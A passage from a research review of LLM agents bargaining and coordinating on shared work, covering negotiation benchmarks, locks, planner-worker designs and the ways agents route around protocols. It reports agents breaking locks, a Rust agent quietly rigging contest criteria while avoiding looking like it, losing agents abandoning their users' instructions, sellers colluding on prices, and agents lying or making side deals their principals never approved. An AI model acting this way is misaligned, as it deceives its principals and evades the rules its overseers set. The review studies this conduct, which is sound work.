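Albayaydh and Zhao consider the smaller spread of results under checking their most robust finding because it appeared in both models, but the evidence is stronger for Llama 3.1 8B. With that model, deals were less predictable under the message rules alone than in free conversation, and adding the checker made them more predictable than in free conversation. With Llama 4 Scout, the checker reduced the spread by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance in 30 trials. They also don't report how often the checker sent a message back, so it is hard to tell how the checker produced the effect.

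Other research suggests that small models and missing information don't fully explain the missed trades. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents information about the other side's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but they didn't reliably get better deals. They often gave the other side something it wanted without asking for something they valued in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. When the agents had to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession before making an offer, individual turns looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient.

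### A program to set the price

If a model is poor at choosing offers, a conventional program can choose them instead. Xia and colleagues tried this in 2024, after finding that models did much worse as buyers than as sellers. Even GPT-4 reached a deal in only 38% of the sessions where some price would have suited both sides. It also lost money overall because it sometimes agreed to pay more than its budget. Larger models didn't reliably do better.

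OG-Narrator divides the buyer's job in two. A program called the offer generator sets the price, and a language model called the narrator puts the offer into words. For example, the program might choose $60 for a lamp, and the model might write that the lamp is lovely but has a small scratch, so $60 seems fair. This division raised the buyer's deal rate from 26.67% to 88.88% and increased profits about tenfold.

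With OG-Narrator, a principal can again inspect the strategy, as with the concession formulas of Faratin and colleagues. A clever message from the seller also can't push the program's offers over budget. But the method was for haggling over one price. For the task with two goods, somebody would have to write a program that could discover what the other agent wanted.

Later work found that training can partly serve the same purpose. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before training, the seller closed 35.5% of possible deals and sold below cost 14.8% of the time. Afterwards, it closed 82.8% and never sold below cost.

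The leading models now negotiate better than simple programs, even without special training. TERMS-Bench measured how much of the available gain an agent won. For example, if a seller will accept $60 and a buyer will pay $100, a buyer who gets the price down to $72 has won 70% of the gain. Three simple programs won between 27% and 39% by conceding a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. Twelve of the 13 language models won between 52% and 69%, and made a deal at least 95% of the time when one was possible.

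The exception was GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. It won only 19% of the available gain, less than any of the three programs, but it committed no critical violations, so a checker looking for them would not have flagged it.

These scores measure how well an agent serves its own principal, not whether the two sides found the best deal for both. When price is the only issue, every deal between the buyer's and seller's limits creates the same total value. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), another study of price bargaining, therefore treats the deal rate as the measure of total welfare. An agent can haggle very well over a price and still miss the trade in the task with two goods.

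TERMS-Bench still gives a reason to keep the price separate from the words. Some of its simulated opponents revealed their attitude in what they wrote, and others stayed neutral. All 13 models won less against the opponents that revealed their attitude, by about 1 to 6 percentage points of the available gain, although the extra information should have helped. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much to friendly opponents and responding badly to pressure. Even giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of what its opponent wanted closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best possible strategy.

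### The choice of model

Nearly all the leading models can close a deal, so they differ mainly in how much they get from it. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year, found that agreement rates were too high to distinguish the models. But the share of the bargaining range that an agent kept when buying from suppliers varied from 60% for Kimi K2.6 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.7. The choice of model affected this share about four times as much as the type of supplier did.

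The gap matters more when different models bargain with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Sellers using Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 33.6% of the gain from trade against GPT-5.2 buyers and 21.0% against Gemini 3 Pro buyers. Albayaydh and Zhao's trials could not have revealed this weakness, because each model bargained only with copies of itself.

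Instructions may not make up for a weaker model. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, had a five-minute chat with Claude about their tastes, and let an agent trade for them. When Anthropic reran the markets with different models and instructions, the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. The agents traded well, and the markets fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented. After the chat, an agent was right 61% of the time about which of two books its person would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing.

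A larger comparison of five leading models bargaining with each other may show which have the advantage. Yale University has announced the analysis, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), but the announcement named neither the models nor the winner, so it doesn't yet add to the evidence.

### Honest bids

Classical theory predicts honest play only where the rules make honesty the best choice, as in a second-price auction. Albayaydh and Zhao tested this with the VCG rule and three bidders who valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, so the bidder who valued it at 90 should win and pay 65. Each model played 30 auctions, all with the message rules and the checker in place.

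The right bidder won every time with both models. But Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B's ranged from 75 to 100 and was 90 in only one.

Its errors did not affect the result here, because any bid above 65 would have won at the same price. But against a rival bid of 80, a bid of 75 would have lost the item.

The auction was strategy-proof for both models, because strategy-proofness is a property of the rules, although Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that it held for only one. Honesty was the smaller model's best choice in every auction, but the model failed to choose it. A proof that honesty is best doesn't give an agent the ability to work this out.

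Llama 4 Scout's perfect record doesn't show that it worked this out either. Its instructions contained the number 90, which it may just have repeated. An auction in which the winner pays its own bid would help separate these explanations, because a bidder that understood the rules would bid less than 90.

A company that checked only whether the right bidder won would see no difference between these two models. If it switched to a new model, its agents could start bidding differently, and it might not find out until an auction went badly. The checker as described wouldn't catch this, because it compares a bid with the message rules and not with the bidder's private value.

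In ordinary bargaining, an agent can often gain by lying, and Albayaydh and Zhao don't claim that their alternating-offers protocol prevents it. A buyer with a budget of $100 can write "I can't go above $70" in a valid message, and they acknowledge that their checker can't detect manipulation of this kind. *PieArena* (2026), which compares language models with business students, reports lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates for xAI's models were much lower, some under 10%. All of these models are far stronger than the two Llamas, so greater ability doesn't by itself make agents honest.

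### Three agents and five tasks

Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a task closer to the Contract Net, in which three agents had to divide five jobs. Each agent had private costs, and the aim was to find the lowest-cost assignment that left no agent envying another. All three had to accept the same one of the 243 possible assignments within six rounds.

The agents succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials, and the assignment they reached had an efficiency of 52.2%. The researchers ran out of their daily allowance of model calls before they could finish the planned 30 trials or begin the other two conditions. They also found that their software gave agents the same strict format in every condition, so the task could not have shown whether message rules help. Because they had kept no transcripts, they couldn't determine whether the agents had misunderstood the format, failed to find an acceptable assignment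 or run out of rounds.

The failure is therefore weak evidence of what stronger models could do, but it leaves negotiation among three or more agents almost untested, and the conflict over the server involved three. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest allowing more rounds, using a stronger model or letting a majority decide. A majority vote would produce more agreements, but two agents could then give all five jobs to the third, even though it would do better with no deal.

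## Do imposed rules reduce conflict over shared work?

Companies that run large groups of agents on one codebase impose rules about who may change what, and when, instead of waiting for the agents to become good at bargaining. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, tried several sets of rules in the months up to early 2026, while hundreds of agents built a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the main designs, and Lin's longer *Towards self-driving codebases* covers the steps between them. All the agents worked for one principal, so their conflicts were cases of interference.

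### Locks and rejected writes

Cursor first gave its agents equal status and had them coordinate through a shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor required each agent to lock the file before changing it and unlock it afterwards. The other agents had to wait while the file was locked.

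Under this rule, twenty agents completed only as much work as one to three would have without waiting. For example, suppose each task requires the file for 5 minutes and then 10 minutes of work without it. One agent finishes four tasks an hour. Because only one agent can use the file at a time, the whole group can start at most 12 tasks an hour, the output of three agents that never wait.

Cursor's agents made the waiting worse by holding locks too long or forgetting to release them. Some failed while holding a lock, and some tried to take one they already had. Others changed the file without taking the lock, which regimentation would have prevented. More prompting didn't help.

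Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, a method from databases. Agents can read the shared state at any time, but a write fails if the state has changed since the agent last read it. For example, suppose agents A and B both read version 7 of a task list. A saves a change, which creates version 8. When B tries to save a change based on version 7, the system rejects it, and B has to read the list again. No agent waits for a lock, and a crashed agent can't block the others.

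Lin found this simpler and more robust, but the agents were still sometimes confused. They avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes that were unlikely to conflict with other agents' work, and none took responsibility for the whole project. Agents can therefore have fewer conflicts under a rule and still not get the work done.

Both methods suit databases, where a transaction takes microseconds. *Position* (2026) points out that a language model takes seconds to minutes per step, so a lock keeps other agents waiting too long and a rejected write discards a lot of work. *CoAgent* (2026) raises the same objection and proposes repairing the affected part of an agent's work instead.

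A low conflict count can also mislead. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) compared 300 sessions without control, 300 with locks and 300 with a form of optimistic control, all using GPT-4o. Locks eliminated one type of error by silently dropping every conflicting action. In a task where one agent edited and another reviewed, both forms of control discarded the reviewer's work in every session.

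### Planners and workers

Cursor next gave its agents different roles. After several versions, it settled on planners, which create tasks but write no code, and workers, which write the code and do no planning. A planner can hand part of its area to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it reports what it did and any concerns to the planner that created the task.

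This arrangement resembles the Contract Net without the bidding. Planners announce tasks, subplanners pass on parts of them and workers report back, but the planner never learns which worker took a task. Smith's managers needed bids because the nodes had different sensors and positions. Cursor's workers seem to have been more or less interchangeable, so a planner had little to gain from choosing among them.

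Two other rules failed, and Cursor dropped them. The first required an agent called the integrator to check and merge every worker's changes, and the integrator became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. The second required completely correct code before every commit (a saved set of changes). A single typo could then halt the whole system, and many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor instead accepted occasional collisions and a small, steady rate of errors, which an agent could clean up before a release.

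The final system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, though commits measure activity rather than how well the browser worked. Lin reports "minimal conflicts" but gives no conflict rate for any of the designs, and Cursor did not compare them side by side on the same task. Cursor also rewrote the agents' instructions along the way, and in a later run the agents reorganised the browser into self-contained parts and worked several times faster, spending far less time waiting for code to compile. The planners may account for much of the result, but Cursor's account doesn't separate their effect from that of these other changes.

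### Claiming part of the work

A group can do without planners if its agents claim pieces of work themselves. Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, tested this on small web apps. One agent writes an outline with gaps marked "TODO", and up to five others fill them in. They all edit one document, which uses a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a structure that merges simultaneous edits automatically so that every copy ends up the same. An agent claims a gap in four steps:

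1. It finds a gap with no name on it.
2. It writes its own name there.
3. It waits 50 milliseconds while the copies update.
4. It checks the name. If its own is still there, it starts work, and otherwise it tries again.

If two agents write their names at the same moment, every copy keeps the same one, so only one agent goes ahead.

Pugachev ran six tasks 50 times with agents working in parallel and 50 times with agents working one after another, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how the parallel runs differed.

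| Task | Time taken | Amount of code | Time per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | −21% | −11% | −11% |
| Registration form | −7% | +10% | −15% |
| Text editor | −7% | −12% | +6% |
| Dashboard | +29% | +98% | −35% |
| Timer | +36% | +82% | −25% |
| Algorithm visualiser | +39% | +189% | −52% |

Parallel work was faster on three tasks and slower on the three where agents wrote far more code. Pugachev emphasises time per character, which improved on five of the six. This measure overstates the benefit, because extra code doesn't help someone waiting for a dashboard unless it improves the dashboard. Claude, which also graded the apps, gave the parallel versions higher marks for performance and lower marks for code quality, and the overall marks were almost the same.

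Automatically merging text can leave the code inconsistent. If two agents define the same function, the document keeps both definitions. Pugachev estimated from a check of 60 runs that 5–10% had such problems. But he also gave figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which don't fit an overall rate that low. The experiment didn't test parallel agents without claims, so it can't show whether claims reduced conflict.

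In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) compared agents with and without claims. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents ten minutes to build software for a financial ledger, and the same model graded the results from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.544 |
| Two agents with separate copies, merged at the end | 0.456 |
| Two agents with shared files | 0.575 |
| Shared files and instructions to collaborate | 0.588 |
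| Shared files, instructions, and tools for claiming files and posting messages | 0.669 |

The claiming tool refuses a claim on a file that another agent holds, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing to the file. Cho and Lee see an advantage in this because in one run an agent fixed a teammate's error in a file it hadn't claimed, which a strict lock would have prevented.

The full system clearly beat separate copies, but the merging rule was crude. If both agents had written a file with the same name, the later version replaced the earlier one. The last two rows are a fairer test of the tools, but with only 7 runs in one and 14 in the other, the difference between them could be chance. The full system did worse with larger groups, scoring 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four, so most of the benefit disappeared with the third agent and the rest with the fourth.

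The evidence that claiming tasks prevents duplicate work is stronger. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) reports on a system that combines temporary claims with a shared record of tasks. The system cut the share of completed work that repeated a teammate's task from 78% to zero, and more than tripled the number of different tasks that agents finished per round.

### The same instructions with different models

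Anthropic varied both the instructions and the model in its August 2026 research. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based open-world fantasy game that people could play on the web. Each group had a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours. Some groups could form any teams they chose. Others had to form particular teams, such as core programming and play-testing. In the remaining groups, one agent was the chief executive and the others had to take assignments from it.

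These instructions made little difference to the game, which was bad every time. It didn't run at a speed that suited people, and players would have struggled to understand the interface.

The choice of model strongly affected how the agents worked together. The agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the main version. In groups of 80, agents using Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents using Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

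Agents using Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Anthropic measured sharing as the proportion of code in an agent's files that came from other agents, and it was very low for a typical agent using these models. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, had both a high merge rate and relatively high sharing, though no model's agents shared very much.

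Anthropic averaged the merging and sharing figures over all three sets of instructions, so the figures don't show whether having a chief executive reduced collisions. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, tested the effect of a job title more directly in 1,902 runs with Sonnet 4.6. In some teams, one agent's instructions named it the coordinator. The other agents didn't route their messages through it, and these teams were not reliably more successful.

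This was true even when two agents had contradictory rules about whether an order for zero items was valid. Among teams of four agents that could share files, those with a coordinator passed the tests in 8 of 10 runs and those without one passed in 12 of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. In a later repeat with eight agents, the two kinds of team did equally well. Unlike these coordinators, who had only a title, Cursor's planners created the tasks that workers took.

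### Assigned code or free choice

Dividing work in advance can also put agents in the wrong places. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. For comparison, it ran independent agents that each searched an assigned section of code. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, the coordinating ones found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21.

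The coordinating agents also used more computation, 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) against 6.5 million for the independent agents. The coordinating agents used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent ones 310,000. But roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside the core code where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Counting only flaws in the core code, the coordinating agents used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable by this measure, although it understates the coordinating agents' efficiency because it includes the tokens they spent searching elsewhere.

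Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The coordinating agents could choose where to look, and they built tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. Independent agents with the same freedom might also have found more flaws. The task left little room for conflict, since an agent that misses a flaw doesn't damage anyone else's work. The result is a reason to avoid rigid assignments when jobs are independent, but it is weak evidence about whether discussion prevents collisions.

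### Dividing the work or talking it over

When agents' work interacts, rules about who works where and when have done better than discussion. Mediratta and colleagues compared several arrangements for two agents with separate requests. The table shows how often both requests worked when the agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Costs are relative to one agent handling both requests, and are only for requests that change the same code.

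| Arrangement | Requests change the same code | Code must fit together | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Both work at once, but announce each change and reconcile it with the other agent | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
| One works after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| A manager with both requests gives each to a separate agent | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |

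Announcing and reconciling changes is the nearest thing to negotiation in this experiment. Even with the better of two message systems, its success rate was only 32% when the agents had to change the same code. Taking turns did much better and cost less. The results were similar for three other models, whose average success rate on such tasks rose from 19% to 60% with taking turns and to 27% with announcing and reconciling changes.

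A rule that agents take turns is a simple social law, and it works without either agent persuading the other. It also gives the second agent finished code to build on, so part of the gain may come from better information. But the rule becomes impractical in large groups, because an agent in a group of 100 might have to wait for the other 99.

Dividing the code in advance lets agents work at the same time. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tested a planning program that gives agents separate files and decides whose changes to merge first. In one task, an agent changed a program's invoice amounts from dollars to cents while another agent wrote code to total them. Without coordination, the merged program failed in all 15 runs with Opus 4.8 because the second agent had written its code for the old format. It also failed every time when the second agent received a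 vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. With the planning program, all 15 runs succeeded.

However, the planning program also told the second agent exactly what the new format would be. Muku acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this information from the effect of the merge order. Muku also specified by hand which files each task would affect. In a real project, somebody would have to work this out before the agents started.

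Telling agents to stay apart is less effective than actually separating them. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) had a manager agent divide projects among several other agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The projects involved writing Python libraries or reproducing the work in research papers.

| Arrangement | Score on libraries | Score on papers |
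|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| Manager and team in one workspace, with instructions not to interfere | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Manager and team, with a separate copy of the code for each agent | 59.1 | 63.3 |

Instructions alone helped with the libraries, where the manager could see how the files depended on each other, but not with the papers, where it had to work out the program's structure first. Separate copies did best on both because agents couldn't overwrite each other's unfinished work. But these teams cost about two to four times as much as a single agent and took longer to finish.

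Assigning agents separate files doesn't prevent every conflict, because code in one file often depends on code in another. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) therefore combines separate assignments with a stricter form of optimistic control. Before accepting an edit, the system checks whether anyone has changed the file or any other file the agent had read.

Even this can't catch a disagreement about what the parts should do. Destefanis and Aste had teams write an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. Every failure was about whether to round the figures at each step or only at the end. If three items each carry 33.4 cents of tax, for example, rounding each one gives a total of 99 cents, while rounding only the total gives $1.00. The instructions specified when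 to round, but they were split between the agents responsible for adjoining steps. The teams discussed rounding in every failed run but never agreed.

Agents can sometimes settle a conflict without a fixed division of work or a discussion. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this with agents that chose destinations on a grid. When several wanted the same destination, each separately named the agent that should have it. With five of the seven models tested, the agents agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and with the best model in 99%. If they disagreed, they tried once more, and if they disagreed again, a random draw decided.

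Copies of a model tend to act alike, which leads them to flood a queue but helps here because the agents need to make the same choice. Agents using different models might agree less often. The agents in this experiment also had a common interest in the outcome, which agents with rival principals may not have.

More of the reduction in conflict came from dividing the work than from negotiation. Better models matter too, since Anthropic gave every model the same sets of instructions and only the newer ones merged most of their changes. But Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview managed this largely by dividing up the files on their own. A better model can't make up for missing information, and all three models in Muku's invoice task failed every run without the plan. Sonnet 5's results suggest that models may be getting better at sharing files, though Anthropic doesn't explain how its agents avoided collisions.

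### No test of the Contract Net or bargaining

No one appears to have published a controlled test of the Contract Net or a bargaining protocol on language-model agents in conflict over shared work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives sample code for a Contract Net between language-model agents but doesn't show whether it reduces conflict. *Agora* (2026) uses auctions to assign reasoning tasks according to each agent's confidence and cost, but the agents don't compete for the same files. Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining task is about dividing two invented goods, not shared work.

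The closest attempt is *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents with different principals. Agents declare what they intend to change, and a coordinating program checks for conflicts. In a demonstration, two Claude agents, one responsible for security and the other for code quality, worked on the same small web application. The program asked each agent how to handle their conflict. When the second agent tried to save work based on files that the first had since changed, the program rejected the save. The agents completed the process with about 10 to 15 messages each, but the demonstration had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether they would have done worse without the protocol.

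A test of the Contract Net on coding agents might show little benefit, because bids help a manager choose among contractors that differ, and coding agents in a group are often copies of one model. *MarketBench* (2026) adds that bidding works when agents can estimate their own costs accurately.

The case for testing bargaining is stronger, because nearly all the experiments above used tasks that a single program could satisfy. Dividing files doesn't help three agents that each have orders to move the same backend to a different language. A lock would give the backend to whichever agent took it first, regardless of what the principals preferred.

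## When do agents route around a protocol?

A lock on a shared backend prevents conflicts only if the agents respect it, and some of Cursor's agents changed their shared file without taking its lock. Agents route around a protocol when they reach an outcome its designers meant to prevent. They can do this in four ways.

Suppose several agents share a server, and the rule is that each must book a slot in a calendar and run its jobs only in that slot. An agent ignores the rule if it runs a job in another agent's slot. It games the rule if it books every slot for a week, which the calendar allows. It bypasses the rule if it fills the shared disk, which the calendar doesn't cover, so that other agents' jobs can't run. If booking is voluntary, it can also decline to use the calendar.

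### Ignoring the rules

A written rule that isn't enforced may have almost no effect. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had pairs of agents run rival firms that made the same two products. In each round, a firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could earn more by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one product. They couldn't send each other messages, but they could see each other's past output.

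The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. They counted collusion as severe when output was far more specialised or concentrated than it would be if the firms were competing.

| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% |
| Written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions | 44.4% |
| Program that monitors output, warns firms and fines them | 5.6% |

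The difference in collusion between no rule and a written ban could easily be chance. With the ban, average collusion fell for Grok-4 Fast but rose for GPT-5 Mini. Fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit worked much better, though the agents didn't simply start obeying. The program took action in 81 of the 90 monitored runs and imposed 427 fines.

The fines may not fully explain the program's results. Each round, the program also told firms whether they were under review and how to recover their good standing, while firms under the written ban had to recognise violations themselves. The program also checked for the same output patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so agents could have learned to avoid those particular patterns.

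Penalties failed to prevent crime in another simulation. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where agents based on Grok models could steal, attack each other and set fire to buildings. Victims could report a crime, and a proven report led to a sanction. In one of the studies, half of sanctioned agents' next crimes came within one in-game hour of the sanction. A signed record of every action also made no difference unless something used it to enforce the rules. When the software refused forbidden actions in advance, it blocked all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs.

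The result depends heavily on one character, whose prompt encouraged crime and who received 54 of the 57 sanctions in that study. The researchers also designed the record-keeping protocol they were testing. But the contrast with the market suggests that a penalty matters when it reduces something the agent is pursuing. Fines cut into the money the firms were trying to make, whereas the sanctions in the town didn't change the role the offender was acting out.

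### Gaming the rules

Earlier sections described agents that hid or invented tasks and bidders that misstated their values while sending only valid messages. Agents can also influence the choice of rules. They did so in some of Anthropic's runs with Mythos 5, where a performance contest settled the backend dispute described earlier and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions.

In one of these runs, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favour Rust. It expected Rust to win and described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". In its reasoning, it also told itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the codebase.

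The choice of test matters because each language has different strengths. Rust might do best on speed under heavy load, Go on compile time, and TypeScript on how easily a team of web developers could maintain the program. An agent that chooses the test can therefore strongly influence the result, even if every agent then follows the rules.

There is a good case for the contest. It ended a fight that might have left the server unusable, and the losers kept their word. Unlike a coin toss, it also produced information about performance. People routinely negotiate for criteria that suit them, and the other agents were free to propose different ones.

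The objection to the contest is that the principals had not agreed to it. In the earlier example, a backend in the right language is worth $900 to each principal and an endless fight costs each $100, so a fair draw is worth $300 to each. If the contest gives Rust a 90% chance of winning and the others 5% each, it is worth $810 to Rust's principal and only $45 to each of the others. An agent for one of the others could still reasonably accept the contest if the only alternative was to keep fighting and lose $100. But its principal would be $255 worse off than with a fair draw, and might never find out why.

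The contest was a better way to stop the fighting, but it gave the winning agent no authority to choose the language. The agents could instead have run the same contest and offered the results as advice to the project's owner, who is entitled to decide whether speed matters more than ease of maintenance.

Agents can also follow a protocol's steps while deciding the outcome on a different basis. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate programming tasks and one shared machine to run their code on. In each round, the agents stated how much time they wanted and how much they would bid for it. They could exchange private messages before voting on the order. The researchers told them to treat the bids as the main basis for the decision.

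Some agents instead made side deals, such as taking turns at the front of the queue or giving up a place now in return for a favour later. A panel of language models searched the transcripts for these deals and found agents forming coalitions in 14% of rounds with Opus 5 and 27% with GLM-5.3, but in none with the smaller models. With three of the models, agents sometimes favoured a coalition partner over another agent with a similar claim. GLM-5.3 agents formed no coalitions when they had no memory of earlier rounds.

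Designers of bargaining protocols hoped for some of this behaviour. One agent kept an earlier promise to its own disadvantage, reasoning that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". However, its principal had never approved the promise. An agreement between two bidders to take turns also resembles bid rotation, a common way for companies to rig auctions. Kumar and colleagues show that agents can replace the intended rule, but they have not established whether the side deals made the group's results better or worse.

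### Actions the rules don't cover

Electronic institutions controlled only the messages that passed through them, so sellers could still have fixed their prices by email. Language-model agents have now done something similar in an experimental pricing game that Anthropic ran. Three to eight sellers all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Buyers in such a game go to the cheapest seller, so standard theory predicts that competition will push prices down almost to cost.

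When the sellers had a private channel, they used it to collude. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the sellers matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

When sellers can see each other's prices, they can keep them high without an agreement. Suppose three sellers each pay $10 per item, and buyers want 90 items per round. If all three charge $16, each sells 30 and makes $180. A seller that cuts its price to $15 takes all 90 sales and makes $450, which is $270 more. But the others can see the cut and respond. If a price war then brings everyone down to $10, the seller loses $180 in every later round, and after two of those rounds it has lost more than it gained.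 A seller that expects this response will keep its price at $16 even if no one threatens it.

The private agreements are stronger evidence of collusion than the matching prices, because competition also leads sellers to charge the same price, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the matched prices stayed. Anthropic also mentions no rule against collusion, so the sellers may not have broken any instruction. The experiment shows that sellers won't necessarily compete just because they have no private way to talk. The firms in the market with two products had no private channel either, and they still divided the market between them.

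Rules can leave similar gaps when agents share work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that rules limiting what each agent may change reduced help outside the intended workflow more than rules about whom to ask did. Closing the private channel in the pricing game likewise restricted whom the sellers could talk to, but not the prices they could set.

### Declining to join

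A fair, well-enforced protocol can still fail because agents don't have to join it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied this choice with seven agents at a time, all copies of one model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's common pool. Each member of the group got back an equal share of 1.6 times the pool.

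If all seven agents are in one group, each token an agent contributes earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.23 to that agent. Everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each agent does better by keeping its own tokens. In the group with sanctions, members could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

| Model | Choices of the group with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) |
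|---|---|---|
| **Models without special training in reasoning** | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 |
| **Reasoning models** | | |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 70.5% | 12.6 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 |

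Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were more likely to choose the group without sanctions. Three of the five reasoning set-ups did so more than half the time, while o3-mini at medium effort never did. Joining the group with sanctions didn't guarantee cooperation, since those o3-mini agents contributed only about half their tokens. In the human experiment on which the game was based, about 93% of people had chosen the group with sanctions by the end.

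Some agents clearly left to keep their tokens. An o1-mini agent explained that the group had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. But agents whose cooperation collapsed were also more likely to say they preferred the simpler option, which is a different reason to avoid a group with an extra stage.

These models are now old, and no one appears to have repeated the same choice of groups with newer ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the original, is the nearest follow-up. It tested six models in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the recent models nearly always made the selfish choice, whether or not they were reasoning models.

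The agents could then propose and vote on optional arrangements. One was a contract, under which players paid each other depending on their actions. Another was a mediator, a program that acted for any player who delegated its decision. On a scale where 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperates, the average result was 0.07 with no arrangement, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts.

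A selfish agent might delegate to a mediator, which then plays on its behalf, if delegating never leaves it worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the mediator promises to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If your opponent delegates, you get 2 points by delegating and at most 1 by staying out. If your opponent stays out, the mediator defects for you, as you would have done yourself.

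Members of the group with sanctions had no such assurance. They risked punishment and had to pay to punish anyone else. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding costly punishment to a similar game did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, though its agents could not choose their group. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) also found that optional mediation worked better than seven alternatives, including costly sanctions and contracts, in a simulated market of 18 traders.

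The tendency to cooperate also depends on who made the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 69% to 71.5% for four leading Anthropic models and 1.5% to 6.3% for OpenAI's two newest small models. Instructions probably matter too. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, and their Claude model usually defected when it had no mechanism.

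Even a small loss of time can keep agents from negotiating. When Kumar and colleagues counted negotiating time against the coding agents' deadlines, some agents treated it as a "negotiation tax" and stayed out of the talks. This suggests that agents tend to join a negotiation only when it benefits them.

### Mistake or evasion?

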